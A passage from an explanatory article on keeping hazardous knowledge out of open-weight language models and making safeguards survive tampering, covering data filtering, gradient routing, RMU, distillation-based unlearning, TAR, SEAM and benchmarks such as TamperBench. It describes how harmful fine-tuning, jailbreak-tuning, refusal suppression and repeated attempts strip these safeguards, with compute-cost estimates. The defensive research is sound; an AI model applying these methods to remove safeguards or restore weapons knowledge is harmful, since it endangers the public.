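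K3.1 Pro's scores fit this explanation. It solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor even though material specifically about attacks had been removed, so much of the improvement must have come from general training, which perhaps helped it make better use of what K3 already knew. Casper and colleagues list hacking and cyber defence as an open question for data filtering because the two are so closely connected.

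### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

A filter must classify every document before training, and each hazardous document it misses can affect any part of the model. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the model learn from hazardous documents but is designed to confine what it learns from them to a small group of weights, which the developer deletes before release.

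Training normally works by calculating, for each weight, which small change would improve the model's prediction of the text. These calculated changes form the gradient. Gradient routing divides the weights into a general part, G, and a removable part, H. When the model reads a document labelled hazardous, with prediction error L, the training program makes the usual change to H but none to G:

H ← H − η × (gradient of L with respect to H)

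G ← G

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After training, the developer sets H to zero. If the method has worked, this removes the hazardous knowledge and leaves the rest in G.

The method's main advantage is that it can tolerate some missed labels. Once H has become good at predicting hazardous text, the model tends to use H for unlabelled documents on the same subject too, and much of what it learns from them is stored there. With ordinary filtering, the whole model would learn from a missed document.

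Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In one experiment they trained small models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. When some labels were wrong, the method gave a better balance between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge than data filtering did. Fine-tuning also took about seven times as many steps to restore the biology as it did after a common unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge after training.

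Those experiments are much further from practice than *Deep Ignorance*, let alone Kimi K3.1 Pro. An encyclopedia's biology articles are fairly easy to tell apart from its history articles, and the result doesn't show that the method could separate knowledge of how to attack software from knowledge of how to repair it. If both rely on the same skill, the training program has no good place to put that skill, because it would survive the deletion if it were in G, and deleting it from H would also remove useful programming ability.

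If a dangerous subject can be separated from the rest of what a model learns, one training run could produce two models. A company could keep the complete version on its own servers for users it has checked, and publish the version without the dangerous knowledge. If it filtered the training data instead, it would have to train a second model or supply the missing knowledge from a database to give those users the same information. The published version could still use a biology paper that someone pasted into the prompt.

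## Removing knowledge from a trained model and making the removal last

A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data would have to retrain it from scratch to benefit from filtering. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative, in which the finished model is trained further to remove knowledge. Unlearning research has three aims that are easy to confuse, because a model that meets any of them gives the same useless answer when asked how to make a virus more infectious.

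A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still contains the knowledge, so a user may be able to extract it with a trick. Removing the knowledge prevents this. A model resists retraining if it stays unhelpful after someone trains it again on dangerous material. Removal alone doesn't guarantee this resistance, because even a model that was never trained on virology can still learn some.

Each aim needs its own test. Researchers can test whether a model refuses by sending it harmful requests. They can test what it knows with multiple-choice questions, reading the probability it gives to each option so that a refusal doesn't hide the answer. To test whether the removal lasts, they have to fine-tune the model on hazardous text and then repeat the questions.

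### A public exam on weapons knowledge

The usual test of whether knowledge has been removed is WMDP, the source of the biology questions in *Deep Ignorance*. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, kept the questions safe to publish by asking about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. For example, a cyberweapon needs a way to spread, a trigger and a payload that does the damage, so a model that knows nothing about these parts should be less able to help build one.

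The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Before publication, experts from at least two organisations checked every question, and the team removed any that specialists considered sensitive.

Li and colleagues kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions private. One model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. That suggests the public questions are a fair substitute for more dangerous ones, at least in multiple-choice form. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The researchers thought a low score was more informative, since a model that fails probably lacks the knowledge an attacker needs, but that inference depends on what caused the model to fail.

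### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published the exam together with an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Newer methods have largely surpassed RMU, but researchers still use it as a standard comparison.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, it represents every token by a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU changes these activations for hazardous text and keeps them steady for other text. It needs the original model, which stays frozen, and a copy to train. The training minimises a loss with two parts:

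L_forget = average over hazardous tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over ordinary tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The symbols have the following meanings:

- t is a token in the text.
- M_updated(t) is the list of activations for that token at one chosen layer, ℓ, of the copy in training. M_frozen(t) is the corresponding list in the original model.
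- u is a random direction. The program draws a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, scales the list to length 1 and keeps it fixed throughout training.
- c sets how far along that direction the activations should go.
- ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two lists, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries.
- α sets how much weight to give to preserving the activations for ordinary text.

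As L_forget falls, every token in a passage about modifying viruses ends up with nearly the same large, meaningless activations, which the later layers can't use. L_retain keeps the activations for ordinary text close to what they were. The method takes little compute because it changes only layer ℓ and the two layers before it.

Li and colleagues took their hazardous text from biology papers and the programming site GitHub. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. They tested RMU on three open models and measured general knowledge with MMLU, the 57-subject exam also used in *Deep Ignorance*.

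| Model | Hazardous biology, before and after | Hazardous computer security, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Scores on the hazardous questions fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, while general knowledge dropped by two points at most. But the overall MMLU score doesn't show the heavy losses in two subjects, introductory virology and computer security. RMU had no harmless virology to preserve, because the ordinary text came from Wikipedia articles on all kinds of subjects. The team had collected harmless biology and programming texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the ordinary text was clearly different from the hazardous text. When the two were similar,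 the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to forget.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the related criticism that RMU disturbs activations indiscriminately, even though hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap inside a model. The paper proposes a more selective version.

### Hidden knowledge

Li and colleagues looked for signs that RMU had only hidden the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to pick the right answers from the model's activations, using half of the questions for training and half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. The team also ran a program that searches for strings of text that make a model comply. It found one that worked on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps the unlearned version still produced gibberish. That test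 used only one question from each subject.

These results show that RMU does more than teach a model to refuse, but the knowledge may still be in the weights, since most layers are unchanged and only receive activations they can't use. Li and colleagues wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They designed it mainly for companies that host their models, which can reapply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes a model and before anyone uses it. For open models, they expected RMU to prevent misuse of a model as downloaded, but said it didn't address relearning.

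*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) measured how much removed knowledge fine-tuning could restore. RMU lowered the hazardous biology score of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70.5% to 31.2%. Fine-tuning then raised it to 57.7%, averaged over 28 attacks, which recovered about two-thirds of the drop.

This alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still in the model, because fine-tuning on biology papers also teaches biology. To find out, researchers can compare the unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using models small enough to train from scratch.

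Researchers trained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on only the same English text. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically and the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster.

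A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same English-only model, then learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The researchers found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Two models can therefore give the same answers but differ in how easily someone can restore a lost ability, so a low WMDP score is not proof that knowledge is gone.

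### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

The third model's slow relearning suggests a remedy. A developer can apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new model with random weights to imitate the result. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and the two models are known as the student and the teacher. For each piece of text, the student tries to reduce

D = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

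Here x runs over all possible next tokens, p(x) is the probability the teacher assigns to x, and q(x) is the probability the student assigns to it. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, so there is no obvious way for it to learn knowledge that no longer affects them.

Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU. In every case the student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

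The student also inherits the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher got 62% of additions and subtractions right and still solved 6.8% of multiplications and divisions. A teacher trained instead to spread its predictions evenly on unwanted material scored 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the other teacher's student.

Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. The damaged weights are

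θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

where θ_unlearned stands for the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise and β is the strength of the noise. In this formula α sets the amount of damage. At α = 0 the weights stay as they are, and at α = 1 only noise remains. In the small-scale experiments, distillation continued until the student regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted material or had gone once through the training data.

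More damage made the model more resistant, but repairing it took more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining takes. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it.

Those figures come from the language and arithmetic experiments, where wanted and unwanted material are easy to tell apart. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. They shrank all its weights by a quarter, added no noise, and repaired the model. It resisted relearning better than the same model with unlearning alone, but scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Some competing methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge.

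The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training did. That is plausible, but only a longer run could confirm it. Many companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. They are the most likely to try a longer run, because unlearning before distillation would add little to their costs.

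### Training against simulated attackers

Distillation can produce a model that starts from something close to ignorance, but an attacker can still teach it. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the teaching itself fail. In their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), the developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model during training and adjusts the original so that the attack works less well. The training looks for weights θ that minimise

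λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ; D_retain)

The first half concerns the model after an attack:

- attack(θ) is the set of weights that an attacker would have after fine-tuning the model.
- D_TR is a collection of hazardous text. L_TR is low when the attacked model still does badly on it.
- E means the average over different simulated attacks.

The second half concerns the model before any attack. D_retain is a collection of ordinary text, and L_retain is low when the model predicts that text well and its activations stay close to their earlier values. λ_TR and λ_retain balance the two halves, and the researchers set them to 4 and 1 for hazardous knowledge.

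They first apply a simpler safeguard similar to RMU, which pushes the activations for each hazardous token towards a random direction of its own. Then the rounds begin. In one round, the training program does the following:

1. It sets aside a batch of hazardous text for measuring the attack.
2. It fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, while keeping a record of the weights from before the attack.
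3. At intervals along the way, for example every four steps, it tests the attacked model on the batch it set aside. It calculates which small changes to the weights would make the attacked model do worse.
4. It returns to the weights from before the attack and calculates which changes would preserve the model's performance on ordinary text.
5. It applies both sets of changes to those weights, and the next round starts from the result.

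In the last step, the program simplifies the calculation by treating the attack as a fixed shift and applying the changes as if they had the same effect at the starting point. An exact calculation would have to follow how each change to the starting weights alters all 64 steps of the attack, which would take too much computation. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds for each hazardous subject.

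The choice of L_TR turned out to be crucial. An obvious choice is to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When the team tried this, the error shot up in the first few steps of the attack, then fell again as the attacker carried on. They switched to entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) × log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability the model gives to x as the next token. H is highest when the model gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. With L_TR = −H, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress in any of the 64 steps. In one later test, an attack still had a high prediction error after 1,000 steps, while the same attack broke an older unlearning method in fewer than 20.

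### What TAR achieved and what it cost

The first version of the paper reported these results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The scores after attacks are averages over up to 28 kinds of fine-tuning, and the general score is MMLU without the subjects closest to the hazardous one.

| Hazardous subject | Hazardous score, no defence | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General score, no defence | General score, TAR |
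|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 57.7% | 24.0% | 31.3% | 67.3% | 54.9% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.6% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 68.2% | 57.9% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 39.9% | 26.3% | 29.5% | 68.2% | 55.8% |

Unlike RMU, TAR kept all three hazardous-knowledge scores near the level of guessing after the attacks. But it lowered the general knowledge score by 10 to 12 points, compared with at most 1.5 for RMU. Since guessing scores 25%, the biology version lost almost 30% of what the original model knew by this measure. A company would hesitate to publish a model that had lost so much, because users could choose a competitor's.

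*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* made more modest claims for TAR in its published version than in its first. The abstract originally claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning, which the published version reduced to hundreds. The original abstract also called tamper resistance a tractable problem, but the published one claimed only that progress was possible. The paper first appeared in August 2024 and was last revised in February 2025, according to its revision history.

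In the meantime, Tamirisa and colleagues had found that the text they used to preserve general ability contained a significant amount of the hazardous material they were trying to remove. This contamination left the model vulnerable to certain inputs even without fine-tuning. The weakness disappeared once they cleaned the data and trained new models.

The other fault was in the order of the training examples. Standard software had failed to apply the team's settings, so the test attacks presented examples to the model only in orders already used in its training. With new orders, the defence held consistently for 500 steps, but results varied from run to run between 500 and 1,000 steps. In the later version, the biology model scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% after them, with a general score of 54.7%. This is still a large improvement on RMU, but weaker than the first result.

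The defence also depends on which attacks the developer thinks of. An attacker might train the model on ordinary text first and then on hazardous biology. When Tamirisa and colleagues left this sequence out of the simulated attacks, an attack that used it raised the hazardous score to 58.7%. When they included it, the score after the same attack was 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch a weakness once they know about it, at least in models they have not yet released.

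TAR still failed against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a comparatively small number of weights and leaves most of the model unchanged. Many people use this technique because it needs less memory than ordinary fine-tuning, so an attacker would probably try it even without knowing about the weakness.

TAR did less to protect refusals. The simulated attacker trained the model to comply with harmful requests, and the defence trained it to prefer refusing even after the attack. After real attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. This improvement is small relative to the drop in the defended model's score on a test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3. The contrast with the biology results suggests that the removal of knowledge is easier to protect than good behaviour, as the experiments with data filtering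 also showed.

Honest users can still adapt a TAR model. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology version on economics texts, which raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and barely changed its hazardous biology score. When TAR withstood an attack, however, the attacked model also lost much of its general knowledge, so a laboratory that fine-tuned the model on its own papers could ruin it by accident if some of them resembled the hazardous material.

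### Models that break when someone attacks them

Some researchers produce this collapse on purpose. The idea goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), which proposed "task blocking", or making a published model hard to adapt to harmful tasks while keeping it easy to adapt to harmless ones. The paper tested this on a language model meant to resist learning to extract demographic information about people. TAR builds on the paper's approach of simulating the attacker during training.

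Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, went further with a method called SEAM. It works on the gradients that fine-tuning follows. Let g_a be the gradient for harmful answers and g_b the gradient for ordinary ones. SEAM trains the model to reduce the similarity between them:

similarity = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ × ‖g_b‖)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖…‖ is the length of a list as a vector. The similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If they are opposed, each step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. Calculating exactly how to lower the similarity would take far too much computation for a large model, so the program changes the weights slightly and compares the gradients before and after.

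The training also increases the model's error on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model in the process. It also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues left out the refusal training, the model's general ability collapsed before anyone attacked the model. Attacks no longer damaged general ability when they left out the opposed gradients instead.

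The SEAM tests mainly used Llama-2-7B and a public collection of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories. Before any attack, the defended model averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original. It could also still be fine-tuned for legitimate tasks. After training on news classification, for instance, it scored 89.7%, compared with 90.0% for the original.

In one experiment, the researchers trained the defence on seven categories of harm and attacked with the other seven. The learning rate in the table sets the size of each fine-tuning step, so a higher rate means a more forceful attack. The harmfulness score comes from a classifier's ratings of the model's answers.

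| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, original model | Harmfulness, SEAM | General score, original model | General score, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 3.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% |
| 0.00002 | 27.1% | 11.7% | 51.9% | 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5% | 1.5% | 50.2% | 47.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 37.3% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5% | 0.0% | 48.9% | 26.6% |

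The original model became harmful and stayed capable. The SEAM model gave almost no harmful answers after the stronger attacks, and the strongest ones left it nearly useless. The gentlest attack worked best against it. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. The gentlest attack barely met that standard, and the resulting model was still less than half as harmful as the undefended one.

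An attacker could also try to protect the model's general ability by mixing ordinary examples into the harmful ones. When harmful examples made up 20% of the mixture, harmfulness rose to 76.6% in the original model but reached only 9.5% in the SEAM model. The SEAM model's general score stayed at 50.8%, so in this case the defence worked without destroying the model's general ability. Fine-tuning on harmless questions that sound sensitive didn't trigger a collapse either, which eases the worry about careless users.

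*CTRAP* (2025) describes a similar defence. Wang and colleagues argue that unlearning selected knowledge is too limited a response to harmful fine-tuning, so the model should unlearn everything if someone tries it. Their method simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to respond by repeating a fixed token. It reportedly outperformed earlier defences on Gemma2-9B, Llama2-7B and Qwen2-7B while preserving performance on harmless tasks.

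All these models are small, and Wang and colleagues say that SEAM's effect on very large ones is still unknown. They also leave open whether an attack could teach a model one particular harmful task while preserving its other abilities. They found that a collapsed model is extremely hard to restore, but an attacker doesn't need to restore it, because they still have the original download. They can change the learning rate or the mixture of examples and try again, losing only the computing time. Once one attempt works, they can share the result with people who could not have managed it themselves.

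## How long safeguards in the weights last under testing

An attacker who can retry without limit needs only one attempt to work, so a fair test of a safeguard has to allow for many attempts, which early tests rarely did. Casper and colleagues note that developers often reported resistance to thousands or more harmful training examples, while outside testers found that the best safeguards added after training lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. They knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release.

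### What a fair test has to fix

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that claims about a model's safeguards should state which attacks they cover, as ratings for household safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

Testing the safeguards in a model's weights requires modifying the weights or the internal processing as well as asking questions. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this to designing buildings for loads several times greater than expected. Tests that only ask questions give a lower bound on the harm a model can do, because a modified copy may do more.

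How long a safeguard lasts under testing depends on the tester's data and computing budget. A few dozen harmful examples may be enough to remove refusals, but restoring missing knowledge takes far more text. The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor measure of effort by itself, since one step can process a few examples or thousands.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

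1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success (p = 20%), five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success, and 40 attempts give 99.99%. A tester who reported the average result would describe this safeguard as mostly effective, although almost any attacker who kept trying would get past it.

Finally, the tester has to check whether the altered model still works. If it no longer refuses any requests but answers them in gibberish, the attacker has gained nothing, and the test hasn't shown that the safeguard failed.

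### Two defences that failed a second test

In 2024 Qi and colleagues retested two defences that their developers had described as durable, TAR and representation noising (RepNoise). Tamirisa and colleagues had first said TAR could withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal processing of harmful questions into noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

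Qi and colleagues used the developers' own models, code and data, but shuffled the order of the training examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates tested, the most harmful RepNoise run was about as harmful as the unprotected model. For TAR, they repeated three attacks on hazardous biology, two of which had failed completely in the original tests, while the third had raised the score to about 45%. In the repeat, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, not far below the unprotected model's 70.5%. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers' measurements were correct but came from too few runs.

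Other small changes had similar effects. Widely used training software made the attacks more reliable than the developers' own code did. The first TAR model also scored around 25% on the standard biology exam, about what guessing would produce, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in an ordinary chat format and read its full replies. Even before anyone modified it, the model contained more knowledge than its exam score indicated. A later version fixed this weakness but overreacted to harmless biology questions.

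Fine-tuning on harmless material also largely undid both defences. A hundred harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions, which is good evidence that the ability had never left the weights. The TAR model largely recovered its hazardous biology score after training only on supposedly harmless text, which Tamirisa and colleagues had used to preserve the model's other knowledge. That result is harder to interpret because they had found some hazardous material in the text they used.

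Qi and colleagues also criticised Tamirisa and colleagues for averaging the results of 28 biology attacks. Twenty of them used the same collection of papers with different settings. An attacker can choose the setting that works best, so the highest score is more informative than the mean.

### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, built a common test that searches for the worst case. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence. The team applied nine kinds of modification to each model:

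- Two fine-tuned it on harmless data, to imitate a developer who weakens a safeguard by accident.
- Three fine-tuned it on harmful data, changing all the weights, changing only a small number, or using several languages.
- Three were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to respond to the kinds of tricks people use in prompts.
- One changed its internal representations as it ran and left the weights alone.

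For every pairing of a model and a modification, a program tried 40 combinations of settings. Among the results that lowered general ability by no more than 10%, the team kept the most harmful one. A model that started at 50% could therefore fall to 45%. The team measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates answers from 0 to 1 by whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is.

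Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A test that measured only harmfulness would have counted this as a successful attack.

All 21 models failed even with the limit, each with a worst harmfulness score above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst score was between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage in 14 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 to 0.82, so an attacker would lose little by choosing a simpler method. Harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness, though much less.

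Larger models were no safer. After fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Part of the difference may come from better answers rather than fewer refusals, because the score reflects both.

Hossain and colleagues also added seven defences to three models and repeated the attacks. Only TAR showed any sign of success, lowering average harmfulness slightly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 0.85 to 0.79, but it had no effect on the other two models. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended result on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' general scores from 38–46% to 7–9% before any attack, and average harmfulness after the attacks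 was still at least 0.70.

The TAR model published by its developers did somewhat better, with a worst score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the original model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues named a method called Triplet as a leading defence in their abstract when they first announced the benchmark in February 2026. In the later abstract, they name no leading defence and conclude that current defences largely fail.

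TamperBench tests whether a model refuses, not whether it lacks knowledge, so these results don't count against data filtering. But filtering hasn't passed an equally demanding test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues ran four fine-tuning attacks on each model, all at the same learning rate, and reported the average. A search over 40 settings that reported the worst result might find a weakness they missed.

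### Scoring the whole course of an attack

A model whose safeguard fails at step 50 and one whose safeguard fails at step 400 can look identical at step 500. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test a model before the attack and every 100 steps during it. At each step t they calculate

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong. Capability is its average share of correct answers on three general tests. Each score is the product of the two, so a high value for one can't make up for a very low value for the other. Dahlgren and Muhamed define the overall result as the area under the curve of these scores, although their published figures appear to be averages over the run.

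Suppose two models start with a safety of 0.75, the result of guessing among four options, and a capability of 0.60. When the safeguard fails, safety drops to 0.35 and capability stays the same. A third model is safe throughout but has a capability of only 0.20. Averaging the six measurements gives:

| Model | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
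| Safeguard fails late | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Safeguard fails early | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Barely usable throughout | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A test that looked only at steps 0 and 500 would rate the first two models equally.

Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models this way, using four attacks of 500 steps each. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, despite having no special defence against tampering. A Llama 3 model trained to withstand disturbances to its internal processing scored 0.321, and the unprotected Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. That difference is too small to mean much, because changing how many examples the attack processed at once moved the unprotected model's score by 0.022. TAR came last, with a score reported as 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the text.

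TAR's average safety was 0.917 and its average capability was 0.144. Guessing would give a safety of about 0.75, so the model answered fewer hazardous questions correctly than guessing would. It probably often gave no usable answer, so an attempt to extract weapons knowledge from it would have failed.

The combined score treats a model that was useless before the attack the same as one that the attack made useless. Designers of self-destructing models want the attack to have that effect, but a model that is useless beforehand is bad for honest users. An unprotected model can also score well. If it answers half of the hazardous questions and 70% of the general ones correctly, it scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 with no safeguard to remove. The separate safety and capability curves are therefore more useful than the ranking.

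### Changes that need no training

Someone who runs a model on their own computer may not need to fine-tune it to get past its safeguards. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested two kinds of tampering that take fewer resources: manipulating the text the model starts from and suppressing its internal representation of refusal.

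The study tested three models: Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary open-weight model; SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, from the *Safety Pretraining* project; and a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard. Safeguards meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning were still brittle under these attacks, which required fewer resources, and the models gave substantially more harmful answers.

This is unsurprising for the self-destructive model, because it collapses only when someone trains it. A developer who tested only against fine-tuning could therefore publish a model whose defence people can avoid by not training it. The study recommends testing models against changes to prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

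Filtering should hold up better against attacks that suppress refusal, because they can't supply facts that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues also disturbed the internal representations of their filtered models. These attacks worked surprisingly well when the test showed the answer options, but not when it hid them. The researchers suspect that the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests from the attacks, rather than biology.

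### What the computing costs

A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a model is

C = 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens, and C is the number of additions and multiplications. Each weight is used in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the program calculates how to change the weights.

For 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion weights,

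C = 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 1.26 × 10¹⁹

In O'Brien and colleagues' training runs, an Nvidia H100 processor performed about 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would finish in 6.3 hours. Customers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent one in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so the rental would cost about $17. At the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, it would cost about $22.

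Real fine-tuning is less efficient. O'Brien and colleagues' attack, which was almost exactly this size, took 17 hours on two H200s, a newer processor. An H200 rented for $4.56 an hour in early September, according to the Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), so the same attack would cost about $155. The table applies both estimates to larger models, still with 300 million tokens.

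| Weights in the model | H100 hours at full efficiency | Cost at full efficiency | Cost at the efficiency of the real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 6.3 | $17 | $155 |
| 70 billion | 63 | $172 | $1,550 |
| 3 trillion | 2,690 | $7,400 | $66,000 |

The model in the last row is roughly the size of Kimi K3. The estimate assumes that every weight is used for every token, but many very large models use only some of their weights at a time, which would lower the cost. But at two bytes per weight, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 75 H100s, and ordinary fine-tuning needs several times more memory than that. The attacker would need the skill to make a large group of processors work together, as well as the money.

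The table also assumes every model needs the same amount of text. A larger model may learn the missing knowledge from fewer tokens, so cost could rise more slowly than model size.

### Data and expertise

Even $66,000 is much less than the $200,000 or more that the WMDP papers and tests cost, and someone seeking real weapons knowledge would have no ready-made collection to use. They would have to know which papers matter, spot omissions and errors, and judge the altered model's advice without an answer key, and a person who can do all that has less need of the model.

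This barrier is much lower for removing refusals, which only hide knowledge the model already has. The 64 harmful examples that Hossain and colleagues used on Llama-3-70B-Instruct would fit in a short document, and writing them requires no knowledge of virology.

Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much the need for data will hinder attackers. AI is also making both kinds of expertise easier to obtain. Coding agents can already do much of the engineering for fine-tuning, and a capable model could help sort scientific papers. Judging whether a laboratory method works is harder to leave to AI, because the final check requires a laboratory.

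### Whether raising the cost is enough

Some people who work on the risks of biological AI models argue that tamper resistance is a moving target. A published safeguard never improves, while computing gets cheaper and attackers get better tools. Suppose a developer wants removing a safeguard to cost at least $10,000 for the next three years. If computing costs fall by a factor of 1.4 each year, removal has to cost

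$10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000

today. That is about 180 times the cost of O'Brien and colleagues' attack. If better training methods also make computation three times as productive each year, the combined factor is 4.2 and the required cost today rises to about $740,000.

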